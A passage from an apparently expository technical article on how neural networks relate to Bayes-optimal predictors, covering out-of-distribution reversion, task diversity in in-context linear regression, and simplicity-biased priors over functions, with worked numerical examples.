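However, Bayesian averaging doesn't produce every shape that a mixture of tasks could represent. Suppose the points lie at 0.5, rise to 1 in the middle of the range, and return to 0.5. One step function jumps from 0 to 1 where the points rise, and another drops from 1 to 0 where they fall. Their average fits the points perfectly. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so each function on its own misses the points on both sides of the middle by about five standard deviations. Bayes' rule weights each function by how well it fits alone, so this pair gets almost no weight. In an experiment with data of this shape, Müller and colleagues found that the exact posterior predictive was much too flat, and they point out that more data would not help.

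More data can even make the optimal forecast worse. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that considers only the 0.3 and 0.6 coins from the first worked example, when the coin being flipped is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the forecasts are as follows.

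| Tosses, half of them heads | Odds for the 0.6 coin | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.54 |
| 100 | about 800 to 1 | 0.60 |

After ten tosses the forecast is almost exactly right, but only because the predictor still gives both coins substantial weight. The 0.6 coin is slightly closer to a fair one, so with enough data the predictor puts nearly all its weight on that coin.

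Müller and colleagues did this calculation without training a network, so it shows what a network would do only if the network follows the reference. In a related experiment, they gave a network trained on sines and lines more and more points from a sloping sine curve, and it did not follow the reference. The exact posterior predictive started well and got worse, as it did for the fair coin, while the network kept predicting a sloping wave. Measured against the reference, this is an error, even though a sloping wave is closer to the truth. The network saw no more points than in training, so an unusually long context can't explain why it departed from the reference.

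In another experiment with step functions, Müller and colleagues moved two groups of points further and further apart, which made the data less probable under the prior. The network followed the exact posterior predictive while the points were still fairly probable. When they became very improbable, it predicted roughly the value of the nearest context point at each position. The exact posterior predictive was still well defined, because it is undefined only for data with zero probability. But a network usually gets no training examples from regions of very low probability either, so its predictions can depart from the exact answer there too.

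### Inputs with zero probability

To see what happens on inputs outside the training distribution, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on a trivial problem: output 0 when the input is 0, and 1 when the input is 1. The networks differed only in their random seed. All predicted well on the two training inputs but gave widely different outputs for the inputs in between. The training distribution gives those inputs zero probability, so none of the networks was more optimal than the others.

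The networks became much more consistent when Müller and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the inputs during training. The noise makes the problem slightly harder, but it gives every number between 0 and 1 some probability, so the optimal forecast is defined everywhere, including for inputs where it previously was not. At 0.5 the forecast is one half, since the input is equally likely to be a shifted 0 or a shifted 1. At 0.4 the odds are already about 22,000 to 1 in favour of 0.

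Which inputs the architecture treats as equivalent can also matter. Müller and colleagues note that if shifting a network's inputs by a constant doesn't change its output, its behaviour on a shifted input is predictable, even when the training distribution gives that input zero probability.

Another remedy is to put a prior on functions defined on all possible inputs, including those that never occur. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction for every input, but outside the training data the prediction depends on the chosen prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an example with two candidate functions that differ at every input. Data from a narrow range are enough to identify the correct function, so the predictor is as certain far outside that range as within it.

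D'Angelo and Henning also carried out exact Bayesian inference for infinitely wide networks, for which the calculation is manageable. They found that the uncertainty away from the data depended strongly on the architecture. With several common architectures, it did not reflect where the training data lay. (An architecture can itself act as a prior over functions.)

### Reversion to the best constant prediction

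The 100 small networks suggest that behaviour outside the training data is arbitrary. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found more order in networks whose inputs have many dimensions, such as images. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a single constant, close to the best prediction that ignores the input:

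$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and the $y_i$ are the $N$ training labels. With cross-entropy, $f^*$ assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With squared error, it outputs the average label.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, images of skin lesions and product reviews, with three kinds of loss. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant. Some of the networks also predicted a variance, which grew with unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution requires. It would have shrunk if unfamiliar inputs simply made all of a network's outputs smaller.

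Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues propose that the weight matrices in a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs tend to lie partly outside those directions, so their signal would shrink from layer to layer until the biases largely determined the output. In the networks that Kang's team examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant prediction.

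Networks do not always revert to the constant on unfamiliar inputs. When Kang and colleagues deliberately altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant. Another network estimated ages from photographs of faces. Its estimates moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They say they cannot yet specify when reversion will occur.

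Their result doesn't conflict with the results from the 100 small networks, whose input was a single number between two training inputs. But the network trained on step functions used the nearest points instead of reverting to a constant, so networks don't all behave alike on unfamiliar data.

The reference distribution also does not imply reversion. Reversion would be optimal if unfamiliar inputs carried no information about the label, but a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. Kang and colleagues assume throughout that the correct label depends on the input in the same way as in training. Their evidence for reversion therefore comes from their experiments and proposed mechanism, not from a proof that reversion is optimal.

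The constant depends on the training loss, which designers can choose. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake, and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. They trained one network to predict the points for each choice, and it declined more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, since "decline" was never the correct label in its training data. It earned about as much as the first network on familiar images but considerably less on unfamiliar ones.

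## The tasks seen in training or the distribution they came from

Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every training sequence, so the training tasks and the distribution they came from had practically the same optimal predictor. To separate these two references, an experimenter has to train a network repeatedly on the same limited set of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

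### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

Each task in their experiment is a vector $w$ of eight numbers. Before training, they draw $D$ such vectors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate, and keep them fixed. To make each training sequence, they pick one of the $D$ vectors at random, draw 16 new random inputs $x_k$, and compute $y_k = w^\top x_k$ plus new noise of variance 0.25. The network predicts each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs, and its loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions.

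The task diversity, $D$, is the number of vectors, which went up to $2^{20}$, or about a million. The main network was an eight-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step. That makes 128 million sequences in total, or two million per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 per task with 32,768.

Both optimal predictors estimate $w$ from the context and multiply the estimate by the new input. The memorising predictor gives each training vector $w^{(i)}$ a prior probability of $1/D$. Because the noise is normal, the likelihood of a vector depends only on the squared errors it would have made so far, and the estimate is

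$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j} \big(y_j - x_j^\top w^{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $j$ runs over the examples in the context. With no examples, this is just the average of the training vectors. The generalising predictor is ridge regression. Since the tasks have variance 1, $\lambda$ equals the noise variance:

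$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + 0.25\, I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two estimates can be. Suppose the only training tasks are $w = +1$ and $w = -1$, and the context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 3$. The task $+1$ predicts $y = 1$, an error of 2, so $S = 4$ and its weight is $e^{-8}$. The task $-1$ predicts $y = -1$, an error of 4, so $S = 16$ and its weight is $e^{-32}$. The odds in favour of $+1$ are $e^{24}$, about 26 billion to one, so the memorising estimate is 1 to nine decimal places. Ridge regression gives $3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4$. With three more identical examples, the ridge estimate rises to 2.82 and the memorising estimate stays at 1.

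The better estimate depends on where the task came from. If the task is one of the two training tasks, the average squared error in estimating $w$ after one example at $x = 1$ is about 0.07 for the memorising predictor and 0.20 for ridge. If the task comes from the normal distribution, the memorising predictor's error rises to about 0.43, while ridge's stays at about 0.20.

### Two different changes as the number of tasks grows

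With up to about 64 training tasks, the trained network's loss closely followed that of the memorising predictor. The network did as well as possible on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. The results changed gradually as the number of tasks increased past 64. The network's loss on new tasks fell well below the memorising predictor's and approached that of ridge regression, and its loss on the training tasks was no longer the lowest possible.

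The better-known threshold, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), is where the effect of additional training data reverses. Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, without adding any tasks. Between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge, which fits the expectation that a network matches the memorising predictor more closely the more often it sees the same tasks. From $2^{15}$ tasks upwards, the extra data moved them closer to ridge. The reversal occurred in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead.

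From this they infer that, with unlimited data for each task, the gradual change would become a sudden jump from one predictor to the other. They are extrapolating from a fourfold increase in data, although they later increased the data eightfold for a smaller network and the threshold did not change.

The networks were also tested on tasks that lie between two training tasks, rescaled so that their vectors were not unusually short. At the midpoint, a network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising predictor. With 1,024 tasks it did better, but not as well as ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. The memorising predictor did poorly at the midpoint in all three cases, so the network trained on 32,768 tasks cannot have been making the same predictions.

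### Doing better on new tasks by missing the training optimum

These results are puzzling because the training loss doesn't measure performance on new tasks. The loss is an average over the $D$ training tasks, and the derivation from the training loss to the posterior predictive shows that the memorising predictor minimises it. A network that matches ridge therefore does well on new tasks only because it has not minimised its training loss.

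As the number of training tasks grows, the memorising predictor gets closer to ridge on those tasks, so the network gains less by memorising. On new tasks, though, the memorising predictor is still clearly worse than ridge at the threshold, and the gap is larger when the vectors are longer. Raventós and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, and found thresholds of roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the vectors, so a given number of training tasks covers it less well. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the network was about equally close to ridge at every length, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge as the vectors got longer.

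The network might instead memorise the tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training vector in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the network still did better on new tasks than this modified predictor. Imprecise storage of this simple kind therefore does not explain the result, though a network's memory errors need not be so uniform.

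The network might also just need more training. Raventós and colleagues examined this with a four-layer network, whose threshold lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. When it had few tasks, its predictions first approached ridge and then moved away. The time of closest approach grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the predictions kept approaching ridge until the end of training, well past the time this formula gives. Raventós and colleagues take this departure from the formula as a sign that the network learns differently above the threshold. But they acknowledge that the training was finite and that the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was falling towards zero.

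Transformers might tend towards ridge regression whatever the tasks are, because it is such a common procedure. To check, Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and for which ridge regression is not optimal. The threshold again lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and above it the network approached the best performance for Laplace tasks. This is good evidence that the task distribution matters, and not just a tendency of the architecture towards ridge regression. The comparison is a little weaker than in the normal case because they estimated the best performance from another transformer, trained on a new task for every sequence, so a bias common to both networks would not show up.

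The size of the network and the training procedure also affect the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training, consistently lowered the threshold but made predictions above it less accurate. Making the eight-layer network wider had no visible effect, but making the four-layer network wider or deeper raised the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that networks with wider internal layers memorised more, as expected if memorising many tasks takes capacity that small networks lack.

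Lack of capacity would explain why a network fails to memorise, but not why it learns ridge regression rather than another imperfect predictor. Raventós and colleagues suggest that training has an implicit bias that works like weight decay. As further evidence, they averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite set of tasks and the other on a new task for every sequence. When the finite set had about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the averaged network's loss was almost as low as that of the two originals. With fewer tasks, its loss was much higher. Training on many recurring tasks therefore seems to lead to nearly the same solution as training on tasks that never recur.

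### The meaning of "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues put the word "non-Bayesian" in their title, but in the paper they claim only that above 64 tasks the network is non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". They also describe ridge as the Bayesian estimator for normally distributed tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose objection to the term "non-Bayesian" was discussed earlier, use the same two predictors and agree about which one the network resembles.

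Their objection seems right as a point about language, because Bayes' rule does not supply a prior and a predictor can only be Bayesian relative to one. But the reply would be too easy if any prior were allowed, since a great many predictors are optimal for some prior. The generating distribution is a defensible choice here because the experimenters wrote it down before training, and the Laplace experiment shows that the network's behaviour changes when the distribution does.

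It is harder to explain how the network came to behave as if it had this prior, since its data came from $D$ particular vectors and not from the whole normal distribution. One possible explanation is that it behaves like Cagnetta and Christensen's finite-corpus learner, which moves from the generalising predictor to the memorising one as data accumulate. A network that generalises early in training, or with few sequences per task, could therefore be doing what an ideal Bayesian with the same data would do.

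However, this account doesn't fit the finding above the threshold. More sequences per task give the ideal learner more information about which tasks recur, so on average they should move it towards the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues found that the network moved towards ridge regression instead. If that is what happened, the network departs from Bayesian inference even under a more generous description of what it knew about its tasks. So the disagreement about the word depends partly on the empirical question of whether memorisation really stops above the threshold.

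### Whether memorisation continues above the threshold

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, repeated the regression experiment and followed the losses throughout training. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, their network first became as good as ridge on new tasks and then got worse again. They call this forgetting. At the end of training, its loss on new tasks lay between those of the two optimal predictors. With up to 64 tasks, the network ended up matching the memorising predictor, and with 4,096 or more it matched ridge and did not forget. (The figure of 4,096 marks where forgetting no longer occurred within their training runs. It does not measure the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, which depends on comparing runs with different amounts of data.)

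For intermediate numbers of tasks, the better reference depends on the stage of training. Ridge would have predicted the network's behaviour on new tasks well partway through training, but neither predictor would have done so at the end. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same reversal in regression, classification, and predicting coloured balls drawn from urns, a task mathematically equivalent to the model of text with random topics.

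They also argue that memorisation continues above the threshold, and present this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues. Their argument depends on how one measures the similarity of a network to the two predictors. Raventós and colleagues relied on its distance from ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance,

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)} + 1\right),$$

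where $h$ is the network, $G$ the generalising predictor, $M$ the memorising one, and $d$ the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 for a network identical to $G$ and 1 for one identical to $M$.

The reason this can matter is easiest to see when $d$ is the mean squared difference. Write the network's predictions as

$$h = G + a(M - G) + e,$$

where $a$ is how far the network has moved from $G$ towards $M$, and $e$ is the remaining error, uncorrelated with the difference between them. If $\Delta$ is the mean square of $M - G$ and $\varepsilon$ that of $e$, then

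$$d(h,G) = a^2\Delta + \varepsilon, \qquad d(h,M) = (1-a)^2\Delta + \varepsilon,$$

and $d_{\text{rel}}$ is exactly $a$. Training reduces $\varepsilon$, which brings the network closer to both predictors at once. Suppose that $\Delta = 1$, and that during training $a$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The distance from ridge then falls from 0.21 to 0.09, although the network has moved towards memorisation.

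Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks. Over 100,000 training steps, the network got closer to both predictors but approached the memorising one faster, so the relative distance rose. They think the network would likely move away from ridge at every task diversity they examined if training went on long enough.

This does not amount to a refutation. Their regression networks were trained on at most 4,096 tasks, with a noise variance of about 0.03 and about 13 million training sequences, whereas Raventós and colleagues used a variance of 0.25 and 128 million sequences. They regarded 256 and 512 tasks as above the threshold because the network still generalised at the end of training. Raventós and colleagues count a number of tasks as above the threshold if more data bring the network closer to ridge, and even their small network needed more than 2,048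 tasks for that. The result shows that a network's distance from ridge can fall while memorisation grows. It does not show whether memorisation was growing in the networks trained on 32,768 tasks, but computing $a$ for those networks at several points in training would.

There is some evidence that memorisation was not growing much in the small network above the threshold. Its distance from ridge fell in nearly the same way as that of a network that got a new task for every sequence and so had no recurring tasks to memorise. Their final accuracy was also similar. If the first network had been memorising at an appreciable rate, the two should have diverged, but they stayed close over about a billion sequences.

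On the other side, Wurgaft and colleagues managed to produce the switch to memorisation in the urn task at higher diversities by training for much longer. They ran two million steps with 256 urns and ten million with 512, compared with 100,000 steps for smaller numbers, and gradually lowered the learning rate. When they kept the learning rate constant, the relative distance sometimes stopped rising before it reached 1. A network can therefore stay partly between the two predictors for a long time. Their own model of the transition, which weighs a predictor's loss against its complexity, implies that the time until the switch can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give similar outputs. In that case generalisation would last however long one trained, much as Raventós and colleagues claimed, but because the training loss barely distinguishes the predictors.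 (According to Wurgaft and colleagues, a theory of transformers with a simplified form of attention, linear attention, also yields a change of solution as task diversity increases.)

### How the generating distribution shapes what a network can do

Regression tasks differ only in their coefficients, but Panwar and colleagues also tested whether networks generalise to new families of functions. They took the 55 products of two inputs that can be formed from ten inputs, squares included, and defined each family by choosing ten of these products. Functions within a family differ in the coefficients of its ten products. There are about 29 billion such families, and each network was trained on between 10 and 5,000 of them. Networks trained on few families did badly on new ones. As the number of training families grew, networks improved on new families and got worse on those from training, until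 they performed equally well on both. By then they behaved like a network trained on the full range of families. So networks also trade training performance for generalisation when new tasks differ in form from the training tasks.

In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues built functions from waves of ten frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten, the network showed no preference among frequencies. When the maximum frequency varied between training functions, low frequencies were more common, and the network's predictions favoured them after only a few examples. A training distribution weighted towards high frequencies reversed the preference. The network's preference within a context thus reflected the distribution that generated the training functions, rather than a general preference for smooth functions.

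Theorists have recently begun to derive performance from the generating distribution. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026), every training sequence has a new task, and the tasks at test time come from the same distribution. For squared error, a predictor's expected loss is the sum of a variance that no predictor can reduce and the predictor's mean squared difference from the optimal prediction. Wakayama and Suzuki call this second part the Bayes gap. They measure error against the noise-free value, so the variance reflects only uncertainty about the task. In the one-dimensional example, ridge has an error of 0.20 on new tasks, all of it unavoidable, while the memorising predictor has an error of 0.43, so its Bayes gap is 0.23. The distance from ridge that Raventós and colleagues measured on new tasks is this gap divided by the number of dimensions.

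For a simplified transformer that gives every example in the context equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the gap. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network computes, $d$ is the number of values in an example, $\alpha$ measures how smooth the target is, $N$ is the number of training sequences, and $p$ is the number of examples in each. The last term does not shrink when the sequences get longer. Since each sequence brings one new task, many examples of a few tasks cannot replace a larger number of tasks. The theorem does not apply when tasks recur, as they do in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, because there a new sequence need not bring a new task.

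Wakayama and Suzuki also consider inputs from a different distribution than in training. The unavoidable part then depends only on the new inputs and the tasks. The Bayes gap can grow, and their bound on this growth is proportional to how far the input distribution has moved. Most of the risk from unfamiliar inputs in this setting therefore comes from the network no longer approximating the optimal predictor, which is still well defined.

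The shape of the task distribution matters as well as the number of tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, with heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme tasks are much more common. In the one-dimensional example, if the single observation is $x = 1$ and $y = 10$, the optimal estimate under normally distributed tasks is 8, because a task as large as 10 is almost impossible under the prior. If the tasks instead follow the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the optimal estimate is about 9.9. A network that approximates the optimal predictor for the heavy-tailed distribution would adapt better to a test task far from the typical ones.

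In Azizian and Hasan's theory, heavy-tailed task distributions make it easier to identify the right task from the context, especially when the test tasks differ from those in training, but they widen the gap between the training loss and the loss on new tasks when training data are scarce. Their experiments test this trade-off on randomly fluctuating processes, some with long memory. The wider gap makes sense, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution may contain no extreme tasks at all, or one so extreme that it accounts for much of the training loss.

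## A preference for simple functions as the prior

Raventós and colleagues suspected that a bias in the training procedure led their networks to learn ridge regression. But the bias could also be present before training, if most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions. The prior would then be a property of the architecture, and we could measure it without any training data.

### The functions that random weights compute

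Consider a network with a single unit and a single input $x$, which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $wx + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Draw $w$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The output for 0 depends on the sign of $b$, and the output for 1 on the sign of $w + b$. Both contain $b$, so their signs agree three times in four. That gives the four possible functions these probabilities:

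| Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

Each of the two constant functions is three times as probable as each of the others, although nobody built in a preference for them. Suppose the training data contain only the input 0, with the label 1. Two functions fit, and Bayes' rule rescales their probabilities to 3/4 for the constant function and 1/4 for the other. The prior therefore assigns probability 3/4 to an output of 1 for the input 1, about which the training distribution provides no information.

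For any network, the prior over functions is

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[N(\theta) = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $N(\theta)$ is the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$, $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which we draw the weights, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two functions are the same and 0 otherwise. In other words, $P(f)$ is the chance that an untrained network with random weights computes $f$.

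Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis first proposed that this prior explains why networks generalise, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They used a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of input values, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. If they were equally probable, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

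In samples of up to that size, some functions appeared many times. The frequencies fitted the rule that the function of rank $r$ has probability $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, or about $1/(89r)$. Under this rule, the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less probable. The sample could cover only the first ten or so of these orders of magnitude, so the rest is an extrapolation. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of outputs compress well. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

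### Why simple functions might be common

Algorithmic information theory suggests a reason. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some chosen general-purpose computer. Suppose all programs have $L$ bits and we pick one by tossing a coin $L$ times. If the shortest program for $f$ has $K$ bits and the computer ignores whatever comes after it, the remaining $L-K$ bits can be anything. At least $2^{L-K}$ of the $2^L$ programs therefore compute $f$, which gives it a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. The coding theorem adds that the true probability is not much higher, so

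$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

holds approximately.

A network's weights are not a program for a general-purpose computer, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on a related result by Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues, which covers many kinds of map from inputs to outputs:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}$ is a computable estimate of the complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. This is only an upper bound, so a map that made all functions equally probable could also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that any map is biased. The evidence that networks are biased comes from their experiments.

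The strength of the bias matters a great deal because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity is about equally probable. If each has probability $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability of a level grows as $2^{0.1K}$. A complexity of 120 bits is then about a thousand times as probable as one of 20 bits, although any particular simple function is still far more probable than any particular complex one.

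### Changing the prior and predicting what training finds

Researchers had found it hard to change this bias much, so they could not show that it caused good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it by varying $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the normal distribution from which they drew the weights. They used the same 128 inputs and a ten-layer network with tanh activations. When $\sigma_w$ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, in which small differences between inputs fade from layer to layer. When $\sigma_w$ is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, in which those differences grow.

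The prior was estimated from 100 million random draws. With $\sigma_w = 1$, all levels of complexity were about equally probable, as the coding theorem suggests. With $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that together they had most of the total probability.

Next they chose target functions of varying complexity. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. On simple targets, networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer test errors than networks with $\sigma_w = 8$. The networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ usually arrived at a function simpler than the target,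 while those with $\sigma_w = 8$ usually arrived at a more complex one. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

This comparison has a weakness, because $\sigma_w$ also sets the weights from which training starts. A large $\sigma_w$ might harm generalisation through its effect on training and not through the prior. The more informative result is that Mingard and colleagues predicted which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ randomly chosen ones with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Grouping functions by complexity, they predicted

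$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,(1-\epsilon_K)^m,$$

where $S$ is the training set and $\epsilon_K$ is the error of the most accurate functions of complexity $K$. If these are wrong on one input in sixteen, for example, 64 training examples reduce the probability of that level to about 0.016 of its prior value, before rescaling. The factor $P(K)$ comes from random weights and the other factor from the target, so neither depends on training a network.

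For three targets and several training set sizes, the prediction matched the main features of the results of a thousand training runs, with both values of $\sigma_w$. This is good evidence that the prior influences the outcome of training. But the prediction covers only the complexity of the learned function, not the function itself. It also requires the correct labels for all 128 inputs, so it can explain results on known problems but can't forecast a network's answers where the correct labels are unknown.

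Increasing $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers also led to more test errors on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. For the digits, Mingard's team confirmed that a larger $\sigma_w$ made complex functions more probable under the prior. The networks were too large for the team to calculate the likelihood, so the agreement here is only qualitative.

A preference for simple functions is not optimal in general, even where it explains a network's success. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner does equally badly on inputs it has not seen. The preference helps only when most targets are simple, which is an assumption about the tasks.

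### Simple on which machine?

No procedure can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function. A function's complexity also depends on the computer used to define it. If a program of $c$ bits makes computer A imitate computer B, then a function's complexity on A is at most $c$ bits more than on B. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives this argument in a post on the Alignment Forum and treats $c$ as typically small for the machines one might use.

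That is reasonable when there are enough data to make a few bits unimportant. It is less reassuring for functions that 128 bits describe completely. A difference of 20 bits changes $2^{-K}$ by a factor of about a million, and for any function, we could design a computer that produces it from a one-bit program. We therefore need to choose a reference machine to call a function simple, just as we need a reference distribution to call a solution optimal.

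Practical estimates of complexity involve similar choices. The compression-based estimate depends on the order in which the function's outputs are listed. A function that copies its first input produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones in the usual order, which compresses very well. Listing the inputs in a random order makes the same function look random. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for a function and how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. Simple functions were more probable by all of these measures, but the measures differed in which regularities they detected, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which best captures those in real problems.

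### Measuring simplicity by the architecture

One can avoid choosing a computer by letting the architecture define simplicity. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, call a predictor simple if a large share of the network's weight settings produce something close to it. They consider a learner that averages over all weight settings, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule. Let $w(\Theta_0)$ be the prior probability of the settings that lie within a divergence of $\epsilon^2$ from the true source. Over $n$ symbols, the learner's average excess loss per symbol is at most

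$$\epsilon^2 + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{w(\Theta_0)}.$$

In the one-unit network we can set $\epsilon$ to zero. A constant function then has a total excess loss of $\log_2(8/3)$, or about 1.4 bits, and each of the other two functions has a loss of 3 bits. The total number of functions or weights does not appear in the bound, and Feder and colleagues use this to explain why very large networks can learn from limited data. They assume that the network can express the true source, and argue that this assumption is not very restrictive for such flexible models.

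Under this definition, a function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another. Feder and colleagues point out that all functions in a linear model are about equally complex, whereas a deep network has both very simple and very complex ones, because many weight settings produce the same function.

This prior is compatible with a prior over tasks, and Feder and Urbanke use both to explain their transformers. During training, how hard the Bayesian predictor is to learn depends on how simple it is for the architecture. Once the network has learned it, how well the network predicts a new sequence depends on how probable the sequence's source is under the task prior. A network could therefore come to behave like ridge regression because many weight settings approximate it.

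Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, has a measure of its own. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a trained network's weights and consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume usually follows

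$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the formula has an additional logarithmic factor.) A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, then $\lambda = 1$, and making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller makes the volume 10,000 times smaller. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$, and the same change makes the volume only ten times smaller. Put another way, each halving of the tolerance takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights.

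The coefficient $\lambda$ does not depend on a reference machine or change under smooth changes of the weight coordinates, but one must choose how large a neighbourhood to examine, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes. A more important limitation is that $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, because the loss is an average over that distribution. Changing a weight does not affect the loss if it alters the network's output only on inputs that never occur in training. A low coefficient therefore shows that the solution is simple on the training distribution, but is little evidence of how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a related measure of volume that can use the divergence between networks' outputs instead of the loss, so it also applies to networks that are not at a minimum of the loss.

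### A bound for unfamiliar inputs

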